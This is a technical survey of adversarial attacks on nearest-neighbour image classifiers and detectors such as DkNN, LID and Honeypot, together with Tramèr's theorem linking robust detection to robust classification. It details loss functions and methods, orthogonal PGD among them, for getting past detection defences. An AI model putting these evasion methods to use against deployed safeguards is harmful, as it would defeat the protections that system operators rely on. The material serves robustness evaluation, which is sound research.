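In the 2019 paper that re-implemented DkNN on MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner did this with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Their attack picks $m$ guide images $g_i$ from one wrong class. It then looks for an altered image $x'$, within the attack radius, that minimises

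$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} s\big(\|f_\lambda(g_i)-f_\lambda(x')\|-\tau_\lambda\big), \qquad s(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4u}}$$

Here $f_\lambda$ gives the features at layer λ. The threshold $\tau_\lambda$ is the average distance from a training image to its *k*-th nearest neighbour in that layer, so it estimates how close a guide image must be to get a vote.

With a threshold of 0.5, a guide image at distance 0.7 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at distance 0.3 adds 0.31. Lowering the sum therefore brings guide images inside the threshold. A guide image at distance 1.9 adds 0.996, but the gradient there is almost 60 times weaker than at 0.7, so the attack mainly wins votes from guide images that are already near the threshold.

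Sitawarin and Wagner used 75 guide images per attack and kept both the guide images and the thresholds fixed for all 400 gradient steps. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, DkNN's accuracy fell from 98.83% to 17.44%, and at 0.3 it fell to zero. They also compared their attack with the first-layer attack of Papernot and McDaniel at equal limits:

| Attack | Limit on the change | DkNN accuracy | Mean credibility of successful attacks |
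|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer features | ℓ∞ 0.2 | 88.9% | 0.08 |
| Smoothed vote | ℓ∞ 0.2 | 17.4% | 0.10 |
| First-layer features | ℓ2 about 3.5 | 50.0% | 0.14 |
| Smoothed vote | ℓ2 about 3.5 | 0.6% | 0.38 |

In the examples shown, most of the attacked images' neighbours in the first layer still had the true label, while nearly all of those in the last layer had the wrong one. A few of the altered digits might also mislead people, such as a 4 whose closed top makes it look like a 9.

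The new attack is much stronger than the first-layer attack, but its advantage over an ordinary attack is less clear, because plain BIM had already done about as much damage at a radius of 0.25.

A credibility threshold of 0.1, which cuts clean accuracy to 91.15%, still caught most of the attacks. It let through 28% of the adversarial images at radius 0.2 and 43% of those at 0.3. Every attack at 0.3 had changed the label, so DkNN accepted a wrong label for 43% of the test images, and its robust accuracy with detection was at most 57%. At 0.2 it was at most about 77%.

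These limits are probably too generous, because the attack was not designed to raise credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner expected that more guide images, more steps or a smaller threshold τ would raise it. They still considered credibility a more robust warning than softmax confidence, but thought that using it rejected too many clean images, even on a task as easy as MNIST.

### Updating the guide images

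In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, published a year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) found that their first attack was far from optimal. The distance from the altered image to its *k*-th nearest neighbour changes as the image moves, so a threshold fixed at the start becomes wrong. The image may also move closer to training examples of its true class that were not among the guide images, and these can outvote the wrong class.

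The new attack recomputes the threshold and the guide images at regular intervals, for example every 20 steps. Half of the guide images now come from the true class, so the attack can push the image away from them. For a plain nearest-neighbour classifier it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big\{w_i\big(\|g_i-x'\|^2-\tau^2\big)+b,\;0\big\}+c\,\|x'-x\|^2$$

The sign $w_i$ is 1 for guide images of the wrong class and −1 for those of the true class. A guide image's term drops to zero once the image is on the desired side of the threshold by at least a tiny margin $b$, which prevents ties. The last term keeps the change small, and its weight $c$ is chosen by binary search. For DkNN, the attack sums the first part over all layers.

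A search that starts from the clean image can get stuck, so the attack also restarts from the nearest training images of other classes. Those starting points are already misclassified, and the search only has to bring them closer to the clean image.

The next table gives the mean ℓ2 change needed to fool each MNIST model, over 100 images that the model labelled correctly. Higher values indicate greater robustness. Sitawarin and Wagner used the Carlini–Wagner attack for the two networks without neighbours. "Robust features" means features from the adversarially trained network.

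| Model | Clean accuracy | 2019 attack | 2020 attack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8% | – | – | 1.40 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | – | – | 2.83 |
| Plain neighbours in pixel space, *k* = 5 | 96.7% | 3.32 | 2.19 | – |
| DkNN | 98.8% | 1.99 | 1.75 | – |
| DkNN, robust features | 97.7% | 2.68 | 2.46 | – |
| Neighbours in one late layer | 99.1% | 2.10 | 1.52 | – |
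| Neighbours in one late layer, robust features | 98.7% | 2.93 | 2.30 | – |
| Web-scale scheme re-created on MNIST | 98.4% | 2.01 | 1.26 | – |
| Web-scale scheme, robust features | 96.8% | 2.70 | 2.40 | – |

Ranking the methods by their results under the 2019 attack would have given the wrong order. Against that attack, plain neighbours and the late-layer method with robust features seem to beat adversarial training, and the web-scale scheme seems clearly better than an ordinary network. Against the 2020 attack, nothing in the table beats the adversarially trained network, and the web-scale scheme with ordinary features is slightly easier to fool than the network without it.

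DkNN adds some robustness to an ordinary network, raising the change needed to fool it from 1.40 to 1.75. With robust features, DkNN seems to reduce robustness, lowering the needed change from 2.83 to 2.46, although clean accuracy rises by about a percentage point. The attacks on the two systems differ, so small gaps between their results mean little.

#### The cost of high credibility

The mean change of 1.75 for DkNN comes from counting any wrong label as a success, and Sitawarin and Wagner report that most of these images had very low credibility. They then changed the stopping rule so that the attack kept an image only if enough of its neighbours had the wrong label. The mean change rose to 3.39 when about 98% of the neighbours had to have the wrong label (a credibility of at least 0.275), and to 4.03 when all of them did (a credibility of 1).

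People can easily see changes of this size, and the altered digits take on features of the target class. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility may be a good filter for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, unless a better attack or choice of guide images proves otherwise. This is the best evidence for DkNN from a test that targeted it.

However, to force an attacker to reach a credibility of 0.275, the defender must set the threshold at 0.275, and calibration then allows a false-alarm rate of about 27%. At the more practical threshold of 0.1, the attacker would need a change somewhere between 1.75 and 3.39.

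Sitawarin and Wagner also did not determine whether the original web-scale scheme is robust. They think the attacks used to test it on ImageNet were weaker than theirs, which makes its robustness hard to judge. But their own version used MNIST, and they had to search carefully for settings that worked, so they could not conclude that the full scheme would fail.

### Imitating the vote with a network

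An attacker can also train a small network to imitate the vote and take gradients from that network. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, attached a single fully connected layer to one of the base model's layers. They trained it to predict the share of an input's neighbours with each label, then ran FGSM and BIM through it.

The shares matter because DkNN adds up votes across layers. A layer in which 40 of 75 neighbours are dogs has the same winner as one in which all 75 are, but contributes far fewer votes for "dog". If $p_j$ is the true share for label $j$ and $q_j$ the predicted share, the main training loss is

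$$\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

which is zero only when the two sets of shares match. A smaller term rewards predicting the winning label.

BIM worked better on all three data sets when it went through the imitation, though ordinary BIM already did most of the damage. DkNN's accuracy fell from 16.8% under ordinary BIM to 6.0% on MNIST, from 17.9% to 10.2% on SVHN, and from 16.3% to 12.9% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

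Li, Chen and colleagues report a mean ℓ2 change of 1.49 on MNIST, smaller than the 1.75 that the 2020 attack needed. DkNN may therefore be less robust than it appeared in 2020, though the two papers trained separate networks and may have averaged over different images. In another test, adversarial images with a mean change of 3.0 had a mean credibility of 0.46, which is also better for the attacker than the 2020 results. A credibility threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of the attacks in one setting but rejected 48% of clean images.

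Raghuram and colleagues needed neither guide images nor a second network for the attack on their own detector. Every training image counts towards its class with a weight of $e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is its distance from the altered image in a given layer and σ sets how quickly its influence fades. The attack adds up these weights over all layers and minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+\lambda\log\frac{\text{total weight of the true class}}{\text{total weight of the target class}}$$

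where λ is now a constant that trades the size of the change against the vote. Nothing has to be updated by hand, since an image's weight grows automatically as the altered input approaches it.

### Getting past local intrinsic dimensionality

Smoothing is not always necessary. Athalye and colleagues defeated the LID detector of Ma and colleagues with an attack that did not account for the detector.

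They began with the adaptive attack that Ma and colleagues had tried. The gradient of its LID term describes only the distances to the image's current neighbours. The image may need quite different neighbours to reach a low LID, and the gradient doesn't point towards them. The resulting images either kept their correct label or still set off the detector.

Athalye and colleagues therefore dropped the extra term and searched only for high-confidence mistakes. They tried two versions of the detector, one trained on Carlini–Wagner images and one on FGSM images. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.015, about half the usual limit, the attack reduced the base model's accuracy to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of clean images.

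The two rates multiply to about 95%, the share of images that are both misclassified and accepted. The 5% accuracy for the defence in the paper's summary table may come from this figure, although the table lists that accuracy at a radius of 0.031.

This is probably because the detector had learned to recognise images just over a decision boundary, where neighbours from several classes mix. An image pushed deep into the wrong class may have neighbours no more mixed than those of a clean image. Athalye and colleagues question whether a high LID is typical of adversarial inputs in general or only of those from some attacks. They also note that Ma and colleagues intended LID only as a way to study such inputs, not as a defence.

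### Exact attacks on plain nearest-neighbour classifiers

Every result so far depends on how good the attack was, but for the simplest neighbour method the smallest successful change can be computed exactly. A one-nearest-neighbour (1-NN) classifier gives each input the label of the closest training image, without using a network. It divides the input space into *Voronoi cells*, one per training image, each containing the points closer to that image than to any other. To change the label, an attack must move the input into a cell of another class.

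Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, both built exact attacks on this idea. To make an input $z$ closer to a wrong-class image $x_j$ than to a true-class image $x_i$, the change $v$ must satisfy

$$v\cdot(x_j-x_i)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(\|z-x_j\|^2-\|z-x_i\|^2\big)$$

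This condition is linear in $v$, because the squared terms in $v$ cancel. Finding the shortest $v$ that satisfies it for every $x_i$ is a quadratic program, which computers can solve exactly in reasonable time. The attack solves one such program for each wrong-class image and keeps the shortest $v$.

Sitawarin and Wagner assumed in 2019 that the smallest change that fools a 1-NN classifier always points straight at some wrong-class image. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that it need not. For instance, if the input is at (0, 0), a true-class example is at (0, 3) and a wrong-class example is at (2, 3), the boundary is the vertical line x = 1. The input reaches this line after moving a distance of 1 sideways, but it would have to move 1.8 if it headed towards the wrong-class example.

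On MNIST, the exact method found a mean ℓ2 change of 1.49, compared with 1.76 at best for moving towards nearby wrong-class images. The exact method was fast because simple bounds ruled out all but two or three of the roughly 54,000 quadratic programs for each digit.

#### A check on the gradient attacks

Exact answers can also be used to measure how far a gradient attack falls short. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) did this for classifiers that distinguish 3s from 5s, trained on 2,000 digits.

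| *k* | Voronoi attack | Its running time | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 (exact) | 30 hours | 3.43 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 2.99 (approximate) | 11 hours | 3.91 | 2.97 |
| 5 | 3.25 (approximate) | 44 hours | 3.98 | 3.09 |

At *k* = 1, the 2019 attack overestimated the smallest change needed by 39%, and the 2020 attack by 11%. Each gradient attack took five minutes or less. Nobody has computed the exact smallest change for DkNN, because points equally distant from two training examples in a network's feature space don't form flat boundaries in pixel space. The DkNN figures could be too high by a similar amount or more.

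The exact attack also becomes impractical for larger *k*, since it needs a region for each possible set of *k* neighbours. With 2,000 digits and *k* = 3, there are over 1.3 billion such sets. The approximate version tries only the regions around nearby wrong-class images.

Wang, Liu and colleagues can compute a guaranteed lower limit on the smallest change needed to alter the classifier's output, for any number of neighbours *k*. For a classifier that tells 0s from 8s, the average smallest change is between 2.27 and 2.49 at *k* = 1, and between 2.18 and 3.79 at *k* = 9. These limits don't show whether using more neighbours makes the classifier more robust.

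### Why the number of neighbours matters

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, found that if *k* stays fixed as the training set grows without limit, robustness falls to zero wherever the true label is uncertain.

To see why, suppose that inputs around some point are cats with probability 0.9 and dogs with probability 0.1. The chance that a group of five neighbours is all dogs is 1 in 100,000. But a large enough training set contains a million separate groups of five within any small distance of the point, and about ten of them will be all dogs. An attacker only has to move the input to the centre of one of these groups.

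The accuracy of 1-NN may look acceptable even as its robustness in uncertain regions disappears. For example, if the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time, 1-NN approaches an error rate of 9.5%.

The robustness of a *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches that of the best possible classifier if *k* grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $n$ the number of training examples. For MNIST, with $d$ = 784 and $n$ = 60,000, this expression is about 22,700, before multiplying by an unknown constant. That is nearly four times the number of training images of any one digit, and about 300 times the 75 neighbours that DkNN uses per layer. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri accept that such a *k* is impractical, and leave open whether a smaller *k* would be enough.

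#### Removing misleading training examples

One proposed defence keeps *k* = 1 but deletes training examples until those with different labels are far apart. It always keeps examples whose own label and surroundings are clear. In tests on 1s and 7s from MNIST, it was slightly less accurate than ordinary 1-NN under small attacks and more accurate under large ones.

Yang and colleagues prune the training set to the largest subset in which examples with different labels are at least twice the attack radius apart. Because the most accurate classifier is not necessarily robust, they aim instead for the classifier with the highest share of inputs that are labelled correctly and keep that label under any change within the radius. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) later proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on such a pruned set approach this target as the amount of data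 grows.

The lack of robustness at small *k* also depends on labels being uncertain. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that nearest neighbours become robust with enough data where each label is certain. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) seeks the same advantage for neural networks by letting the training attack move anywhere within an image's Voronoi cell, instead of within a ball of fixed size. Cells of different classes never overlap, and they are larger where the training data are sparse.

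### One nearest neighbour against adversarial training

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, argue that natural image classes are separate enough for 1-NN to be a serious baseline. Their main guarantee is that an input keeps its label under any ℓ2 change smaller than half the gap between its distances to the two nearest classes. For example, if the nearest cat is at distance 6 and the nearest dog at distance 7, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label "cat", because the cat is still less than 6.5 away and the dog more than 6.5 away.

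They compared 1-NN with the adversarial training method TRADES on the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They trained with TRADES against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and chose its settings separately for each pair.

| | 1-NN | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.1% | 92.7% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 58.8% | 73.4% |
| Robust accuracy, ℓ2 1.74 | 53.0% | 27.9% |

Hagai and Weiss conclude that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, while 1-NN resists any small change. But an attack with an ℓ2 limit of 1.74 differs substantially from the training attack. The limit is over three times the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10, and it allows every change that the ℓ∞ limit allows, along with many others. Guessing would be right half the time on these two-class problems, so 53% is a weak result. Hagai and Weiss don't recommend 1-NN on raw pixels in practice, but hope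 similar guarantees will be possible in better feature spaces.

Their MNIST results contain an error. They report that 1-NN has a robust accuracy of 79.4% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and 85.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 8.4. This ℓ2 ball contains the whole ℓ∞ ball, so robust accuracy on the same images can't be higher within it. The exact attacks needed a mean change of only about 2.5, far below 8.4, to turn 3s into 5s or the reverse. If the same calculation produced the CIFAR-10 figures for 1-NN, they may be too high as well.

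### A 2026 attack on feature distances

Recent work has extended adaptive attacks to other detectors that measure distance in feature space. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies attacks that reverse the usual goal by changing an image heavily without changing the classifier's label. These images should be easier to detect because the changes are so large, with an ℓ2 size of about 12 on CIFAR-10.

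One detector used the Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input's features with the average features of each class and adjusts for how much those features normally vary. The detector caught every altered image when the attacker ignored it, but none when the attack also minimised this distance. This second attack succeeded as often as the first and didn't change the images more. It also worked equally well against a detector fitted to separate data, so an attacker only needs to know what type of detector is in use.

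A detector based on the nearest training neighbours did worse still, flagging none of the altered images even without an adaptive attack. One detector with separate statistics for each class seemed to resist, but only because its threshold had been set on the same data used to fit it. It wrongly flagged 77% of new clean images.

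## How to judge a claim that a detector is robust

Several neighbour detectors did well in their original tests but later failed against better attacks, so it would help to recognise an implausible claim before such an attack exists. This is fairly easy for classifiers, because years of adversarial training have shown roughly what is achievable. Researchers would immediately doubt a new classifier with 95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Detectors have no comparable track record, but Tramèr proved that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier, so claims about detectors can be checked against the record for classifiers.

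### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose that a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 80% at an attack radius of η. Tramèr's theorem then guarantees a classifier, with no option to refuse, whose robust accuracy is at least 80% at η/2. It is also at least as accurate on clean images as the detector. The classifier handles a received input $x'$ as follows:

1. Run the detector on $x'$. If the detector accepts the input, return its label.
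2. If the detector rejects $x'$, search for any point $z$ within η/2 of $x'$ that it accepts, and return the detector's label for $z$.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

Suppose the detector succeeds on an image $x$ at distance η, meaning that it labels $x$ correctly and gives no wrong label to any point within η of $x$. An attacker moves the image to $x'$, at most η/2 away. If the detector accepts $x'$, its label is right, because $x'$ is within η of $x$. If the detector rejects $x'$, the search will find an accepted point, because $x$ itself is accepted and lies within η/2 of $x'$. The search may find a different accepted point $z$, but by the triangle inequality $z$ is at most η/2 + η/2 = η from $x$, so the detector's label for $z$ is also right. The classifier therefore correctly labels every image on which the detector succeeds at η, even after any change of up to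 η/2.

Suppose images are points on a line, the clean image is a cat at 0, and η is 8. The detector labels points from −3 to 3 "cat", rejects all other points up to a distance of 8 from 0, and labels points beyond that "dog". An attacker with a radius of 4 moves the image to 4, which the detector rejects. The search covers 0 to 8, where the only accepted points are labelled "cat". If the attacker and the search each had a radius of 5, the attacked image could be at 5 and the search could reach 10, where it might find a point labelled "dog".

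The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds for any distance that satisfies that inequality, including the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker can repaint one block of pixels up to a given size. Two small patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single small patch could make, so the triangle inequality fails.

### The same search as HCNN

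Tramèr's construction is the HCNN search, except that it looks for inputs the detector accepts instead of inputs with high confidence. For example, a detector might accept an input when the base model's confidence is at least *p*, for some *p* above 1/2. This detector succeeds on an image at radius δ if the base model labels the clean image correctly with confidence at least *p* and no wrong label reaches *p* anywhere within δ. MCN (HCNN with no distance penalty) then also gives the right answer, if its search reaches back to the clean image and stays within δ.

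For an attack radius η and a search radius ξ, these last two conditions are ξ ≥ η and δ ≥ η + ξ. The largest attack radius that satisfies both is η = δ/2, with ξ = δ/2, which is the half radius in Tramèr's theorem. Wu and colleagues published this search four years earlier, but only for confidence. Tramèr's version works with any rule for accepting inputs, including one based on training neighbours.

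The closest match is NCN, the variant that returns the nearest point with confidence at least *p*. Like Tramèr's classifier, it leaves an input unchanged if the detector would have accepted it.

Tramèr compares the construction to the decoding of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. One or two flipped bits produce an invalid message, so the receiver can *detect* up to two errors. To *correct* errors, the receiver picks the closest valid message, which works for only one error. If 000 becomes 011, the closest valid message is 111. In the analogy, clean images correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's change corresponds to the flipped bits. A detector that detects changes of up to η similarly allows a classifier to correct changes of up to η/2.

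### From a classifier back to a detector

Conversely, one can use a classifier with 70% robust accuracy at η/2 to build a detector with at least 70% robust accuracy with detection at η. The detector searches within η/2 of the received input for a point that the classifier labels differently from the input. It rejects the input if there is one, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

Take an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly everywhere within η/2. The detector accepts the clean image, because the search finds no other label. Now suppose that an attacker found an input $x'$ within η of $x$ that the detector accepts with a wrong label. The classifier would then have to give that wrong label to every point within η/2 of $x'$. But the midpoint between $x$ and $x'$ is within η/2 of both, and the classifier gives it the true label, so no such $x'$ exists. (Tramèr states this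 result for any metric, but the proof needs one in which midpoints exist. They do for every norm.)

Tramèr's detector rejects any image whose label an attacker could change within a radius of η/2. This includes many clean images, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's *robust* accuracy at that radius. CPR, the consistency check of Chen and colleagues, quickly approximates the same idea by using PGD for the search. To resist attacks of 8/255, Tramèr's detector would search a radius of 4/255, whereas CPR searches only about 1.4/255 to limit false alarms.

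Together, the two results make robust detection and robust classification equally hard, apart from a factor of two in the radius and the time needed to run the searches. Limits on classifiers therefore carry over to detectors. If no classifier for some task can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy at a radius of η, then no detector can have both at 2η. (The paper gives η/2 for the detector here, which appears to be a slip, since the theorem supports only 2η.)

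Certified defences, whose robust accuracy is mathematically guaranteed, closely match the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the certified classifier that Tramèr examined reached 39% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255, and the certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those radii, they reached 33% and 32%.

### What the slow search leaves open

Neither construction is currently practical, because both depend on a perfect search of a ball in input space, and no known method can guarantee such a search for a large neural network in reasonable time. A defender of a surprising detector could therefore accept the theorem but reply that it only implies the existence of a very slow robust classifier, which may be much easier to build than a fast one.

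Tramèr answers that nobody knew how to make a classifier robust by letting it run more slowly. The construction takes a trained detector and does all its extra computation at test time, without any more training data. Yet more data seemed to be what robust classifiers needed. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 *training* images, so it has enough computing power to fit them, but it fails to generalise to new images. More recently, *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with guaranteed Lipschitz constants, cites a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

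The answer is less certain than it was in 2022. Purifiers use a lot of computation on each input, and TARO, a variant of one of them, was much more robust than the best adversarially trained classifiers in its developers' own tests. If that lead holds up, slow methods can be much more robust than fast ones, and an implausible-looking detector would be somewhat easier to believe. For now, the theorem works best as a plausibility check. If a detector's claimed robustness looks implausible, either its developers have found a far better way to classify images under attack and haven't reported it, or their measurements are wrong.

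### Fourteen published detectors

To apply the check, Tramèr first worked out what each detector's published results implied:

$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \;\ge\; \text{clean accuracy} - \text{false-alarm rate} - \text{missed-attack rate}$$

This is a cautious estimate, because the failures can overlap. Tramèr then halved the attack radius and looked up the robust accuracy of the best available adversarially trained classifier at that radius. Many papers report only an AUROC, which doesn't give the two error rates at a given threshold, so Tramèr's choice of 14 detectors depended partly on which papers published usable figures.

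For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than any known. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and the detector of Raghuram and colleagues, two of these, use nearest neighbours in the training data.

| Detector | Data | Detector's ℓ2 radius | Implied robust accuracy at half the radius | Best known classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
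| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |

The last row comes from a clean accuracy of 95%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a missed-attack rate of 19%, which leaves 56%.

The MNIST result for the same detector can't be right, and this can be shown without the theorem. A radius of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker who wants to alter a 3 can usually submit a genuine 5. The detector must then either accept it as a 5, which counts as a successful attack, or reject an ordinary digit. Since it accepts at least 80% of clean digits, it can't also stop 95% of attacks of this size. The adaptive attack in the original paper must have missed these genuine digits.

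The LID figure, a 99% success rate, comes from fixed attacks, which Tramèr treated as an approximation of the worst case. The comparison shows that this rate can't be the detector's true robustness unless LID is also the basis of a classifier with record-breaking robustness. It doesn't show that Ma and colleagues made a false claim, because they had not intended LID as a defence.

The other two detectors passed the check: one had an implied accuracy of 66% against a known 79%, and the other 30% against a known 55%. Passing means only that a claim is unsurprising, and a detector with modest published results can still fail completely.

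### Checking the HCNN paper's figures

Wu and colleagues' results for the confidence threshold do not amount to an extraordinary claim. At an attack radius of 0.020 and *p* = 0.95, robust accuracy with detection is at least 76.7% among images that the base model labels correctly, by the recount given earlier. The theorem then implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 76.7% at 0.010, but the base model already keeps the right label on 89% of these images at that radius. The most generous reading of the published figures would raise the 76.7% to 85.7%, which is still below 89%.

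The converse shows how much room is left for a better detector. With the same base model, a perfect search within 0.010 would give a detector whose robust accuracy with detection is 89% at 0.020. By the same reasoning, the base model's 86% at 0.015 would give a detector with 86% at 0.030.

| Attack radius | Base model alone | Confidence threshold | Slow detector from the converse |
|---|---|---|---|
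| 0.020 | 78.3% | 76.7% to 85.7% | 89% |
| 0.030 | 65.3% | 60.5% to 76.5% | 86% |

The threshold therefore achieves at most about two thirds of the possible gain at 0.020 and at most about half at 0.030, and it may achieve none. The slow detector would reject 11% of the clean images at 0.020 and 14% at 0.030, which is no more than the threshold rejects.

All of these figures depend on how many mistakes PGD found, so the true figures may be lower. Anyone who built the detector would also have to replace the perfect search with something like PGD, and an attacker could then look for inputs where PGD fails to find a second label nearby.

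### The best current classifiers

The check depends on the best known robust accuracy, which changes over time. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench is 73.71%, for a network with 93.68% clean accuracy. The network dates from 2024, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues is now at 44.04%. The 98 robust models that Bunzel compared average 53.44%.

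Further progress by the same route seems to require far more computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that training the leading model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A scaling law fitted to such models levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.

By the theorem, a CIFAR-10 detector with a robust accuracy with detection above about 74% at 16/255 would imply a classifier better than any on the leaderboard. The published results for two detectors in Tramèr's survey still imply classifiers far better than any listed. One would have a robust accuracy of at least 81% at 10/255 and the other at least 80% at 13/255, while the best listed classifier reaches 73.71% at the smaller radius of 8/255.

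Bunzel's figure for the most robust model, 75.28%, is higher than 73.71% because it is the score under AutoAttack alone. That model is the 73.71% network with an added step, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations of each internal feature around its mean. The step seemed to add 1.6 percentage points. But RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each model, and an attack that used a smooth approximation of MeanSparse reduced this model's accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the network without the step. On another network, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but accuracy fell to 68.94% under the same attack.

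### Testing with an adaptive attack

The theorem can show that a claim is implausibly strong, but only an attack can show that a modest claim is false. Carlini and Wagner set the pattern for such attacks in 2017, when they tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know there is a detector, one who knows the type of detector but not its parameters, and one who knows everything.

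Six of the ten detectors were much weaker than published even against the first kind. Their authors had mostly tested them on crude attacks. For example, one detector that reads a network's hidden layers caught 99% of images from simple attacks. On images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version trained caught 81%, with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

Another detector flagged images with unusual values in certain statistical components. It caught attacks on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner found that it relied on the black border around the digits rather than on a general property of adversarial inputs. Border pixels in clean MNIST images are nearly always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. The difference between clean and adversarial images disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no black border.

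One of the ten detectors, *kernel density*, is close to a nearest-neighbour method. It gives each training image of the predicted class a weight that shrinks with its distance from the input, measured in the last hidden layer, and rejects the input if the average weight is too low. On MNIST, the fully informed attack had to increase its mean ℓ2 change from 2.05 to 3.81 to get past the detector, enough for people to begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the detector was useless even against an attacker who ignored it, because 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than the photographs they came from. Good results for a neighbour method on MNIST may therefore be weak evidence that it works on photographs.

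The hardest detector to defeat switched off random parts of the network and measured how much the predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, and would have seemed fairly robust if they had stopped there. But they then attacked several fixed copies of the randomised network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10 they had to change the images about five times as much as without the detector, though the changes were still invisible.

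Their advice to authors follows from these cases:

- Test against the strongest known attacks, including one designed to fool the classifier and the detector together.
- Report missed attacks and false alarms separately, ideally with the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.
- Use more than MNIST.
- Publish the code.

Later authors did start to run adaptive attacks, but often weak ones, as the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated in 2020 showed.

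#### Why detectors are harder to attack properly

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why adaptive attacks on detectors so often fall short. An attack on a classifier has one goal. An attack on a detector has to produce a wrong label and also keep the detector's suspicion score $g$ low. The usual approach minimises a weighted sum,

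$$L(x') + \lambda\, g(x')$$

where $L$ is now the loss for the wrong label that the attacker wants. If λ is too large, the attack produces an image that looks extremely innocent but still has the correct label. If λ is too small, the label is wrong and the detector notices. Either way the attack has spent its limited change on a goal that it had already met, and no single λ may work from the first step to the last.

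Bryniarski and colleagues drop the sum. At each step, their attack works on the label if the image doesn't yet have the wrong one, and otherwise on the detector. It also removes the part of the step that would disturb the other goal. When it is working on the label, it moves against

$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g$$

which is at right angles to the gradient of the suspicion score. For example, if moving in the direction (1, 1) helps most with the label, and the suspicion score rises in the direction (1, 0), the attack moves in the direction (0, 1). This still helps with the label and, for a small enough step, leaves the score unchanged.

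They used this attack on four previously undefeated detectors from leading conferences. It reduced the protected classifier's accuracy to 0% in all four cases and each detector's AUROC to below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Each attack on CIFAR-10 took only a few minutes.

One of the four, the Honeypot defence, trains a network to respond strongly to a few planted patterns. Attacks then tend to move towards these patterns, which are easy to recognise. In the original evaluation, 2% of attacks succeeded at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01. With the new attack, 100% succeeded at the same radius and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Even when the threshold was set to reject half of all clean images, 93% of attacks succeeded.

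Tramèr's check would not have flagged this defence, even though its published figure was wrong. The defence's clean accuracy of 87%, with 5% false alarms and 2% missed attacks, implied a robust accuracy of about 80% at a radius of 0.005. That was plausible, because adversarially trained classifiers had reached 85% at a larger radius of 2/255, or about 0.008. The 2% also counts only attacks aimed at one particular wrong label, so the proper claim would have been lower still.

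Some researchers train a detector on attacks aimed at it. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), an attacker repeatedly alters images to fool the detector, and the defender updates the detector's weights in response. A detector trained this way still needs testing on other kinds of attack. The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, also trained on attacks aimed at itself, lost most of its advantage when the attacker switched norms.

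### Automating the attack

Designing an adaptive attack takes an expert's time, and few defences are tested with one. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of preprints and found 1,652 papers that seemed to propose defences against adversarial inputs. By their count, later analyses had shown just over thirty published defences to be ineffective. Their benchmark tests whether AI systems can design such attacks.

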